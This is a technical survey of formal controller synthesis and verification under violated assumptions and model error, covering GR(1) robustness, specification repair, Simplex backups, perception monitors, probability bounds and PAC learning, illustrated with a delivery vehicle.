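The operator W is a weak form of "until", so ¬r W g means that no request comes before the next grant, even if that grant never comes. The assumptions are that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before it is granted. The guarantee is a grant one step after each request.

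Suppose the system never grants a request. After the first request, the environment can either send another, which breaks the rule against repeated requests, or send no more, which breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. An assumption fails either way, so the system satisfies the formula without granting any request.

The stricter reading of GR(1) closes the loophole in this example because it requires the system to keep its step-by-step rules until the environment breaks one of its own. The environment has broken no rule when the first grant falls due, so a system that withholds the grant violates the specification immediately. The loophole remains if the guarantee is only that each request is eventually granted, G(r → F g). A system that withholds every grant never breaks this guarantee at any particular step, and it still forces the environment to break an assumption.

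Under the stricter reading, the guarantee also ends permanently the first time the environment violates an assumption. If someone steps out in front of the delivery vehicle once, the proof no longer covers the vehicle's behavior at any later crossing, even if every other pedestrian behaves as assumed.

"Never give up" applies when the controller cannot be sure of winning. In the specification GF(o ∧ X i), for example, the system sets o and the environment sets i. The system must set o one step before i comes true, infinitely often, and no strategy can guarantee this. Setting o at every step is still better than never setting it. In game theory, one strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A sensible controller uses a strategy that no other dominates. Bloem and colleagues report that for a single controller,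 finding a strategy that dominates all others, or showing that none exists, takes doubly exponential time, the same as ordinary LTL synthesis.

### Finitely many errors for finitely many errors

To build a controller that still meets its guarantees as well as possible when its assumptions fail, an engineer needs to define how badly the guarantees may fail. In the synthesis tool RATSY, if the environment violates its step-by-step rules only finitely many times, the system may violate its own only finitely many times.

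The tool adds two variables to the game. The variable okₑ is false at each step where the environment breaks a rule, and okₛ is false where the system does. Every move becomes possible, but illegal moves leave a mark. Robustness is then the condition

GF ¬okₛ → GF ¬okₑ,

so the system may err infinitely often only if the environment does too. The algorithm solves a game in which the controller must satisfy this condition and the original GR(1) condition together. For the two-client arbiter, it can produce a controller that answers one of two simultaneous requests, drops the other and then carries on normally.

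This robustness makes circuits larger and synthesis slower. For an arbiter with two clients, the generated circuit description grew from 85 lines to 501, and synthesis time rose from 0.04 seconds to 0.15. With ten clients, the description grew from 1,072 lines to 90,215, and synthesis time rose from 0.81 seconds to almost an hour. With fifteen, the description grew from 2,215 lines to about 6.2 million, and synthesis time rose from 3.3 seconds to more than seven hours.

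In simulation, the robust arbiters usually recovered from an environment error with at most one error of their own. The definition is much weaker, because it allows any finite number of errors. A delivery vehicle that responded to one careless pedestrian by driving through the next thousand occupied crossings would satisfy it. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) is stricter and requires a system to recover from a temporary violation with as few errors as possible.

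Liveness properties fail at no particular step, so one can count broken properties instead of counting errors step by step. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* (2010) uses the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table, and neighbours cannot eat at the same time. Anyone eating continues until she is no longer hungry, and every hungry philosopher must eventually eat. The assumption is that an eating philosopher eventually loses her appetite. If one of them eats forever, her two neighbours starve, and no scheduler can prevent this without interrupting her. The other two could still take turns. The plain implication allows the scheduler to starve them as well, whereas a scheduler that breaks as few guarantees as possible must keep feeding them.

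### k-resilience

Another approach keeps the guarantees intact as long as violations are rare enough. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) call a system k-resilient if it can recover from up to k faults, any number of times, provided that a short fault-free period separates each group of faults from the next. Ehlers and Topcu adapted the idea to GR(1) in 2014. *DCSYNTH* (2017) defines a version with two parameters, k and b. The guarantees must hold as long as at most k violations occur between one recovery period and the next, where a recovery period is at least b consecutive steps in which the assumption holds.

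Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1 m behind another, and its controller assumes that the leader never brakes sharply. Each sharp braking shortens the gap by 1 m, and at each step without one the follower can widen it by 1 m. A follower that normally keeps a 3 m gap can tolerate two sharp brakings, then restore the full gap in two steps without sharp braking. It can repeat this indefinitely, so it is resilient with k = 2 and b = 2. A follower that normally keeps a 1 m gap is equally correct under the assumption, but it tolerates no violations.

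Under k-resilience, the follower has to choose the larger gap before anything goes wrong. Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, instead add recovery moves to a robot's controller for use after a violation, where such moves exist. According to the survey *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, their method doesn't alter normal behaviour to make recovery possible. Tolerating violations of one assumption can reduce tolerance for violations of another, according to the same survey, in which case Ehlers and Topcu's method gives the designer all the best compromises. Their method works with a chosen k, so a designer who wants the largest possible k has to repeat the computation. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) describes how to compute an optimally resilient strategy directly.

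For the delivery vehicle, k-resilience has limited use. When somebody steps out in front of it on the crossing, a person and the vehicle are on the crossing together, which violates the assumption and the guarantee at the same step. No strategy tolerates even one such violation unless the engineer changes the specification or the vehicle.

### Graded truth values

Both definitions so far need something beyond the original formula, either marked errors or values for k and b. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) instead builds tolerance into the logic. Robust LTL formulas look like ordinary LTL formulas but have five truth values, one for true and four for increasingly serious kinds of false. For "always a", where a is a condition on single steps, the four digits of the value record whether a holds at every step (G a), at every step from some point on (FG a), at infinitely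 many steps (GF a) and at least once (F a).

The value of an implication is 1111, or true, if the right side has at least the value of the left. Otherwise it is the value of the right side. If the implication G a → G q is true in this sense, the guarantee may weaken only as far as the assumption does:

| Value of "always a" | How often a holds | What q must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step | hold at every step |
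| 0111 | at all but finitely many steps | hold at all but finitely many steps |
| 0011 | infinitely often, with infinitely many failures | hold infinitely often |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often | hold at least once |
| 0000 | never | nothing |

The second row is RATSY's condition, and the rows below it extend the idea to environments that keep violating the assumption. The logic also adds a requirement to GR(1), where every assumption and goal has the form GF (infinitely often). If each assumed condition holds at least once, the controller must reach each of its goals at least once, even if some condition stops recurring and ordinary LTL would therefore require nothing. Synthesis remains doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

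Tabuada and Neider consider it an advantage that designers don't have to supply costs or error measures. But the logic gives one collision and a thousand the same value, 0111. The number of failed assumptions doesn't matter either, because a conjunction takes the value of its worst part. The values also describe infinite runs, so after any finite period of driving, the violations so far could be the last or the start of an endless series.

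Nayak and colleagues find a further weakness in the synthesis method. A designer chooses a truth value, and the algorithm returns a strategy that achieves at least this value against the worst environment. The strategy need not do better when the environment makes a mistake in the controller's favour. Their adaptive strategies run automata alongside the controller to detect such mistakes and switch to a strategy for the best value still achievable. A stronger type also gives the environment as many chances as possible to make mistakes, but such a strategy doesn't always exist. Finding either type is 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL synthesis.

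### Repairing the specification

Tolerating a violation limits the damage but leaves the assumption false. If the violation is likely to recur, the engineer may prefer to change the assumption and synthesize a new controller. Georgescu and colleagues start from a realizable GR(1) specification and a recorded run that violated it. They look for weaker assumptions that allow the run, and guarantees no stronger than the originals, that together form a realizable specification. Deleting every formula would meet these conditions, so the difficulty is keeping as much of the original specification as possible.

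Their algorithm can weaken a formula G(A → B) in three ways: by adding a condition to A, so that the rule applies less often; by adding an alternative to B; or by putting "eventually" in front of B. It first weakens the assumptions that the recorded run violated. If no controller can satisfy the resulting specification, it computes a counterstrategy, takes from it a run in which the system breaks a guarantee, and weakens the guarantees until they allow this run. It repeats this until a controller exists.

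In the bus arbiter's recorded run, somebody locks the bus. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption that the bus is always active (G a) and the rule against granting access while the bus is locked, so the resulting controller ignores the lock. The new algorithm automatically weakens "always active" to "always eventually active", which keeps all four guarantees. However, the repaired specification in the paper's appendix also assumes that the bus is inactive only when there are no requests and no grants. If somebody locks the bus while a device is waiting for it, the repaired assumptions fail too.

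Georgescu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the arbiter, a lift, a mine pump and two sets of traffic lights. They compared it with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and then deletes as few guarantees as possible. In all five cases the algorithm returned a single specification, which was better than the baseline's by their own criterion. This criterion prefers stronger guarantees first and then, unusually, stronger assumptions. They argue that overly weak assumptions can lead to unnecessary losses of guarantees later.

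The lift example gives a reason to doubt this preference. Its specification assumes that passengers never have all three call buttons on at once, but in the recorded run all three are on while the lift is at the first floor. The baseline deletes the assumption and loses no guarantee, so the assumption was unnecessary. The learned repair still assumes that all three are never on together when the lift is at any other floor. It fits the one recorded event so closely that the same event at the second floor would violate it.

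The mine pump example is more worrying. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in the recorded run they do. According to the paper's abstract, the repairs keep all the original guarantees, but the repaired specification in the appendix has a weaker methane rule. One step after methane appears, the pump must be off unless methane and high water are both present at that step. The repaired specification also adds the assumption that the two never occur together while the pump is on.

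On a literal reading of these formulas, a controller can satisfy the repaired specification only by switching the pump on as soon as both conditions appear. If it leaves the pump off and both conditions then clear, the water rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off. If it switches the pump on, the new assumption is false and the controller has no further obligations. The specification is thus realizable only because the controller can make the assumption false by running the pump in methane, just as the arbiter can by withholding every grant. An engineer would have to check for this loophole before using the repair.

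The search is also slow. For the mine pump, whose specification has only three variables, the search went through 809 unrealizable specifications and 3,762 realizable ones. Georgescu and colleagues therefore suggest predicting failures and computing the repairs in advance. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) instead repair a specification while the robot is working. When their robot detects a violated safety assumption, it relaxes the assumption to admit what it has observed. If the robot can then no longer complete the task, the method suggests new skills that would let it. Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the method on a mobile robot with an arm.

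### Handing over to a backup controller

A machine in motion needs a response within seconds. The standard one is the Simplex architecture, which combines a main controller that performs well but may have no safety proof, a simple backup controller that has one, and switching logic that selects between them. Engineers first compute a set R of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. At each step, the switching logic computes the states that the main controller's next action could lead to. If any of them lies outside R, the backup acts instead. A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it, however badly the main controller performs.

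The backup must take over while the vehicle still has enough distance to stop. Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², and takes half a second to detect a problem and switch to the backup. It covers 1 m before the brakes act and 2 m while braking, so it needs at least 3 m to stop before the crossing. If the backup is a human operator, and the half-second delay becomes a 2.5-second reaction time, the vehicle needs 7 m.

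Braking is also not always the right backup. Once the vehicle is on the crossing, stopping would leave it in people's way, and driving off may be safer. A monitor for the assumption G(c → X ¬p) gives no lead time, since it raises the alarm only when a person is already on the crossing with the vehicle. To gain time, the monitor has to check an earlier sign, such as somebody walking towards the kerb, but this will cause false alarms because many of these people will stop. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes a driver handover by Li and colleagues in which the controller limits false alarms by checking whether the environment's moves so far match a counterstrategy, which is a strategy that would force the controller to fail. If they don't match, the controller can carry on.

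The proof for the backup also makes assumptions, for instance about how fast people move and how well the brakes grip. Simplex helps only if these assumptions are more reliable than the main controller's. A backup that stops before the crossing and stays there needs little information beyond its own position, speed and braking power, but it no longer guarantees arrival.

No monitor can detect the failure of a liveness assumption such as GF ¬p, since a crossing that has been occupied for an hour may still clear in the next minute. The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "The crossing is never occupied for more than five minutes at a time" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect its failure as soon as the five minutes are over. This assumption will fail more often than GF ¬p, but the vehicle can respond when it does, for example by taking another route.

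### A monitor that relies on the same camera

The monitor described so far has access to the true state of the world. On the delivery vehicle, it probably receives the perception network's output p̂, as the controller does. It can then detect surprising behaviour, such as a person stepping out unexpectedly, only if the network detects the person. If the network misses someone, p̂ stays false, the controller drives on, and the vehicle's log shows no violated assumption, even after a collision.

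The monitor needs evidence beyond the detector's current output to detect a perception error. Two common sources are a second sensor and the detector's earlier output. If a camera-based detector reports an empty road where a lidar-based detector reports an obstacle, at least one is wrong. If a detector finds a person in the middle of the crossing in one image but not in an image taken a tenth of a second later, it has probably lost them, since nobody moves that fast.

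*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many such tests in a graph that links each test to the components whose outputs it compares. The paper distinguishes fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which establishes what is wrong. The right response depends on which component failed, since a vehicle might continue slowly without its camera but not without its lidar. The method treats each component as a black box, so it works for both neural networks and conventional algorithms. Faults include software errors as well as cases where a network runs correctly but misreads an unfamiliar image.

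The deterministic algorithms of Antonante and colleagues look for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. Other versions infer the probable faults with a probabilistic model or predict them with a trained graph neural network. For the deterministic case, they prove a limit on how many simultaneous faults a monitor can identify with certainty, which depends on how much redundancy the perception system has. For the probabilistic case, they bound the monitor's expected number of mistakes.

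Two outputs that share a source of error are not independent evidence, and treating them as if they were can lead to the wrong component being identified as faulty. Suppose a system has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion module that combines their outputs. The camera detector misses a person, and the fusion module repeats the mistake. The camera and fusion outputs now agree with each other and disagree with the lidar output. Based on these comparisons alone, the explanation with the fewest faults is that only the lidar detector failed, even though it was the only component that was right.

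Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by simulating several realistic failures of obstacle detection. Some of the algorithms were more accurate than common baselines. They detected failures early enough for the vehicle to stop before an accident, and they typically ran in less than five milliseconds, which is fast enough for the switching logic of a Simplex architecture. However, the researchers had thought of these failures in advance, so the results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has anticipated.

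Even a good monitor doesn't restore the original guarantee, because it can miss errors too. The most important figure is how often it fails to flag a person the network has missed, and its overall accuracy may be a poor guide to this. Suppose the network misses 100 people in 10,000 encounters. A monitor that catches 90 of these misses leaves 10 undetected. If low sun blinds the monitor's sensor as well as the network's camera, the monitor might catch only 40 and leave 60 undetected, while its accuracy over all 10,000 encounters falls by only half a percentage point.

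## How model error weakens a guarantee

An assumption such as "nobody steps out" either holds or fails, but the error in a learned model is usually a matter of degree. For example, the model may give a probability of 0.010 when the true one is 0.011, or its prediction of the vehicle's position may be off by a centimetre after each step. Such errors don't necessarily void a guarantee, but they do weaken it, usually more over a longer horizon.

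### Errors in probabilities

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance ε of the true one. Then, for a fixed controller and starting state, the probability of any event over T steps differs between model and reality by at most Tε.

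The proof starts with a process that follows the model for all T steps, then switches the last step to the true probabilities, then the last two, and so on. Each change replaces the distribution at a single step, so it shifts the probability of the event by at most ε. After T changes the process is the real one, so the total shift is at most Tε.

With ε = 0.001, the probability can be wrong by at most 0.1 over 100 steps. A controller that meets its specification with probability 0.95 in the model therefore does so with probability at least 0.85 in reality. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1, and from there on it gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

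In the delivery vehicle's model, a person walks out with probability 0.01 at each of the two steps on the crossing. If the true probability is 0.011, so that ε = 0.001, the risk per crossing is 0.0219 instead of 0.0199, a difference of almost exactly 2ε. Over a hundred deliveries, or 200 steps on the crossing, the bound allows an error of 0.2, but the risk only rises from 0.87 to 0.89. The increase is much smaller than the bound because the bound covers the worst case, and here the risk was already high under the model's probability.

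ε is an absolute error, so it must be small compared with the risk being bounded. If the model gives a probability of 0.0001 and the true probability is 0.0011, ε is again only 0.001, but the real risk is eleven times the modelled risk. To use this method to show that a risk is below one in a million over 100 steps, an engineer needs one-step probabilities accurate to better than one in a hundred million.

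The Tε bound is a form of the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on efficient exploration. The original version concerns discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ below 1. Lobel and Parr object that its proof adds a further ε of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability.

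They instead track the overlap, the share of the probability on which model and reality still agree. Each step keeps at least 1 − ε of the overlap, so after T steps at least (1 − ε)ᵀ remains and the error is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.095 over 100 steps, only slightly below Tε, and 0.95 over 3,000 steps. The improvement is larger for discounted reward. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The original lemma allows an error of 99, and the new bound allows about 50.

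No bound that uses only ε and the horizon can do better. Lobel and Parr prove this with a system that never leaves its first state but whose model leaves it with probability ε at each step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how the model is trained rather than from tighter analysis of the same error.

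When an engineer uses the model to choose a controller, the chosen controller can fall short of the best one by up to 2Tε. This is because the model's estimate may be up to Tε too high for the chosen controller and up to Tε too low for the best one.

### Errors in trajectories

Total variation is not a useful measure of model error for a vehicle that follows a planned path. If the model puts the vehicle at 3.00 m and it is really at 3.01 m, the predicted and true distributions have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1, the maximum. The error must be measured in metres here, the same unit as the robustness margin of signal temporal logic.

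Let δ be the largest distance between the predicted and the real state at any moment within the horizon. Suppose every predicate function μ in the formula is 1-Lipschitz, which means that moving the state by some distance changes μ by at most that distance. The distance to a fixed obstacle is one such function. Then if the predicted trajectory satisfies the formula with a margin above δ, the real trajectory satisfies it too.

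Tumova and colleagues define the margin by combining values of μ using only sign changes, minima and maxima. Each value of μ changes by at most δ, and none of these operations can enlarge the change. The margin of the whole formula therefore changes by at most δ, however many operators the formula contains.

If the delivery vehicle's plan includes a 0.6 m margin in its distance from people, staying within 0.5 m of the plan leaves at least 0.1 m to spare. Errors in the person's predicted position also reduce the margin. If the vehicle can be off by 0.3 m and the prediction by 0.4 m, the combined error can reach 0.7 m, which exceeds the margin. A delay can also use up the margin, because a vehicle that follows its path exactly at 2 m/s but runs half a second late is a metre from its planned position.

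The deviation δ comes from smaller errors at each step. Suppose the model's prediction for one step is wrong by at most ε, and the system under its controller takes two states that are a distance d apart to states at most Ld apart. The deviation after the next step is then at most L times the present deviation, plus ε. Starting from zero, the deviation after T steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1),

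or Tε if L is exactly 1. Lobel and Parr mention a similar sum that Asadi, Misra and Littman obtained in 2018 for learned models. With an error of one centimetre per step, the bound is:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

Feedback accounts for the difference between the columns. A controller that keeps measuring its distance from the planned path and steering back can bring L below 1, which keeps the deviation within ε/(1 − L), here 10 cm, over any horizon. Improving the feedback can therefore reduce the deviation more than improving the model. At L = 1.1, the deviation can still exceed a metre after 50 steps even if the model is ten times as accurate. The benefit of feedback depends on accurate measurements, because an error in the state estimate makes the controller steer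 towards the wrong place, which adds to ε at every step.

The vehicle has no such feedback control over pedestrians. If a person walks 0.5 m/s faster than predicted, the predicted position is off by 0.6 m after 1.2 seconds. The vehicle can only observe the person again and replan, which limits how long the error grows.

### Infinite horizons

The probability bound gets worse as T grows, and it can fail completely for properties that must hold forever. Take a model with two states, "safe" and "crashed", in which the safe state always leads back to itself. In this model, G safe holds with probability one. Suppose the real system instead moves from safe to crashed with probability ε at each step. The probability that it is still safe after T steps is (1 − ε)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows, so the true probability of G safe is zero for any ε > 0.

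Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses this chain to show that an arbitrarily small change in the model can shift the probability of satisfying a specification by 1. The effect may take a long time to appear. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, it has an even chance of lasting about 19 hours. The guarantee for any fixed period weakens gradually as ε grows, and only the guarantee for unlimited time drops abruptly.

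*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same kind of jump in a distance used to compare models, which is based on probabilistic bisimilarity. Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if they have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each class of equivalent states. The distance can change abruptly when these probabilities change very slightly, which is a problem if they are estimated from experiments. Fatmi and colleagues define a stricter notion of bisimilarity that makes the distance continuous, and give an efficient algorithm for it.

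Some specifications avoid this collapse. The Tε bound covers any formula that is decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "no collision during the next 200 steps". A recurring goal also avoids it if the system can recover. If the second state in the example is "stopped" instead of "crashed", and the system has some fixed chance of returning from it, then GF safe still holds with probability one for every ε. Discounting also restores continuity, but it changes what the formula means.

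Chatterjee proves that even infinite-horizon specifications change gradually if the model is right about which transitions are possible and wrong only about their probabilities. For a model with |S| states whose smallest positive transition probability is η, an error of at most ε in each transition probability changes the probability of satisfaction by at most

(1 + ε/η)^(2|S|) − 1.

The bound now depends on the number of states instead of the horizon. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is 0.02 for ten states but 6.4 for a thousand, which is too large to guarantee anything.

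Chatterjee considers it realistic to assume that the possible transitions are known, since designers usually know which variables a step can change. This is reasonable for circuits and software but much less so for pedestrians, because an event missing from the data may be either impossible or just rare. If a delivery vehicle crosses roads forever, and each time there is the same nonzero chance that a pedestrian is on the crossing, it will eventually encounter one.

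### Learning a model and a controller together

The jump also limits what an algorithm can learn. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a controller whose chance of meeting the specification is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples it needs must be polynomial in the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such learning is possible for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true.

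Their argument uses a system with two actions. The first leads to the goal with probability p, the second leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the system stays where it is. Repeating the first action reaches the goal with probability one, while repeating the second never does. Until the learner has seen the system leave its starting state, it can only guess which action is which. If p is one in a hundred million, the learner has a 1% chance of having seen this after a million attempts. For any number of attempts, there is a p small enough that the learner will probably still be guessing. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) looks beyond LTL and gives a condition, computable continuity, under which an objective can be learned.

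Positive results therefore require some prior knowledge of the environment. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the learned and true MDPs have the same possible transitions. They use the step-by-step replacement argument to show that if each learned transition probability is within ε/(NT) of the true one, where N is the number of states, then the learned model gives the probability of reaching its accepting part within T steps to within ε. This holds for every controller and every LTL formula. The automaton for a formula may be exponentially larger than the formula itself, which increases the computing time but not the amount of data needed, although a different formula may need a longer T.

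Their algorithm treats states it has seldom visited as if they satisfied the specification, which leads the controller to explore them. Once it has enough data on every state, it returns a controller within 3ε of the best. Model error accounts for 2ε, as above, and the remaining ε comes from stopping at T steps when the specification has no time limit.

In an example with eight states, an overall tolerance of 0.01 and T = 15, Fu and Topcu's algorithm had found the best controller when it stopped after 274,968 steps. But its test for "enough data" looks too lenient. It compares the permitted error with the variance of each estimate, but the likely error is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The reported figures fit this reading. Doubling the tolerance to 0.02 halved the number of steps, to 136,403, while estimates with half the accuracy should need only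 a quarter of the data. For a transition probability near one half, the accuracy that the theorem requires would take about a billion observations of a single action in a single state, so the stated amount of data doesn't support the guarantee.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) presents an algorithm that requires knowing the recurrence time T but not which transitions are possible. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states it can never leave and visited each of them twice. The number of samples for each state-action pair grows as N²T²/ε², and the controller is within 6ε of the best.

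Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where a robot must keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The model has 12 states and four actions, T is 19, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1. With these values, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state to guarantee a controller within 0.3 of the best. The computation took about 40 minutes. Every controller the algorithm found was optimal, so they suspect that far fewer samples would be enough.

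The designer also has to supply T, which Perez and colleagues bound with a formula that uses only the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability. For the grid, where that probability is 0.2, the formula gives more than 20 billion steps instead of 19. A designer who knew only these two numbers would get no usable guarantee, even for 12 states.

### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

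The Tε bound applies the same error to every state, whether or not error matters there. An interval MDP instead gives separate lower and upper limits on the transition probability for each state s, action a and next state s′. The true probabilities can take any values within these limits that add up to one for each state and action.

Synthesis then becomes a game in which the controller picks the action and an opponent picks the probabilities. To bound the risk of reaching a bad state, worst-case value iteration changes the recursion for an ordinary MDP in one place. For states that are not bad, the rule becomes

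Vₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) Vₖ(s′),

where the maximum runs over all distributions P that the intervals for s and a allow. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the real risk over T steps is at most V_T(s).

The maximum is easy to compute. Give every next state its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. Suppose a step can lead to three states with these risks and intervals:

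- a collision, with risk 1 and probability between 0.001 and 0.01;
- a person at the kerb, with risk 0.1 and probability between 0.04 and 0.15;
- a clear road, with risk 0 and probability between 0.8 and 0.95.

The worst case assigns probability 0.01 to the collision, 0.15 to the person at the kerb and the remaining 0.84 to the clear road, for a total risk of 0.025. A wide interval does not weaken the guarantee if the next states are equally safe, which is the main advantage over Tε. However, the result can be too pessimistic, because the opponent may choose new probabilities at every step even if the real ones are fixed but unknown.

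The intervals usually come from counts. Suppose somebody walked out in 100 of 10,000 recorded steps with the vehicle on a crossing. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, gives a 95% interval of 0.01 ± 0.0136, cut off at zero, so the worst-case risk over the two steps on the crossing is 0.047. An exact calculation for counts gives an interval of about 0.008 to 0.012, which lowers the worst-case risk to 0.024.

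A model has many intervals, and all of them have to be right at once. If each of 1,000 intervals is wrong with probability 0.05, about 50 will be wrong. The simplest remedy is to divide a total error probability of 0.05 among them, which makes Hoeffding intervals about 1.7 times as wide. The final guarantee then has two probabilities, the computed bound on the risk and the 95% confidence, based on the data, that the bound holds. The guarantee also applies to people as they behaved when they were recorded, and they may behave differently around the finished vehicle.

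Positions and speeds are continuous, so there are no separate states to count. An engineer can divide the space into cells and compute, for each cell and action, the lowest and highest probability of moving to each of the other cells from any point in the starting cell. The result is again an interval MDP. Larger cells make the intervals wider, but smaller cells quickly become too numerous because their number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

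If the equations of motion are also unknown, the engineer can learn them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's value at each point along with a standard deviation, which is small near the data and large far from it. Including a bound on the prediction error widens the intervals further. Such bounds require an assumption about how smooth the unknown function is. A finite set of data cannot confirm this assumption, because a patch of ice between two measured points can violate it.

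### The cost in data

Establishing a very low failure rate directly takes many trials. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in ten million takes about 30 million trials with no failures, or about 47 million if one of them fails.

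A delivery vehicle that makes 100 crossings a day would need more than 800 years to collect enough trials. A thousand vehicles could do it in 300 days, if the crossings are independent and resemble future ones. A hundred consecutive camera frames of the same pedestrian are not a hundred independent trials, and strictly speaking, the count has to start again after any change to the network. Simulated trials are easy to run, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator, so the simulator's own error has to be added to that bound.

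The same rule gives an upper limit on the probability of a transition never seen in n attempts. This limit is always above zero, so worst-case value iteration over an infinite horizon lets the opponent give the transition that probability at every opportunity. As in the two-state chain, the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is then zero, unless the engineer can rule out the transition on physical grounds or by design.

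Redundancy can reduce the number of trials needed if the components fail independently. When a collision requires two such components to fail together, each needs a failure rate of only about one in 3,200, which takes 9,500 trials to show. A shared cause of failure, such as low sun, removes this advantage, and testing the joint failure rate directly still takes the original thirty million trials.

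Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods cannot give the guarantees these systems need. Exact verification doesn't scale to modern networks, testing proves nothing about untested inputs, and failures of neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to assume a perfect one. They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. As a weaker but attainable goal, they propose a statement of the form

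P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which means that the error rate is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ.

Bensalem and colleagues consider a network running alongside a monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs by the features the network computes from them, and encloses each group in a box. It accepts the network's decision on a new input if the input falls in a box where past decisions were right, and rejects the decision if the input falls in a box where they were wrong. One statistical test bounds the error rate within each box, and a second bounds the chance that a future input falls outside all of them. They leave combining the two tests to future work.

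That missing step affects how much data is needed. Suppose the data fall evenly into 1,000 boxes and contain no errors. Each box has a thousandth of the data, so its bound is 1,000 times weaker than the bound for all the data together, and averaging the bounds over the boxes gives one that is just as weak. The choice of test matters even more. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality as one option, but for an error rate of one in ten million it requires about 150 trillion samples, while the rule of three requires 30 million. Their approach is more plausible for error rates around one in a thousand, which 3,000 error-free samples can support.

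Their case against deterministic guarantees is strong for unconditional claims about a vehicle in traffic but weaker for conditional ones. "If the position estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, the vehicle never hits anything" can be a theorem that holds on every run, regardless of how often different traffic conditions occur. The thirty million trials are then needed to show that the condition almost never fails.

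## Worst-case bounds on perception error

A safety theorem that depends on accurate perception needs a precise statement of how accurate the perception must be, and a proof that this is enough. A perception contract provides both. Let S be a region of safe states and E a set of conditions, such as a range of lighting. The contract is a map M that gives, for each state s in S, a set M(s) of possible estimates. It has two properties:

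- Conformance: for every s in S and every e in E, the network's actual output h(g(s, e)) lies in M(s).
- Sufficiency: for every s in S and every estimate ŝ in M(s), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) is again in S.

A vehicle that starts in S then stays there, by induction over the steps. The proof of sufficiency uses M in place of the camera and the network, so it involves no images. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general definition, in which the network must conform in every state that the real system can reach. Because the reachable states depend on the network's errors, the method avoids circularity by starting with a crude overestimate of the reachable region.

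The sets of allowed estimates must be large enough to contain the network's outputs, but small enough that the closed loop stays safe for every estimate in them. Any network satisfies a contract that allows every estimate, but such a contract is useless for proving safety.

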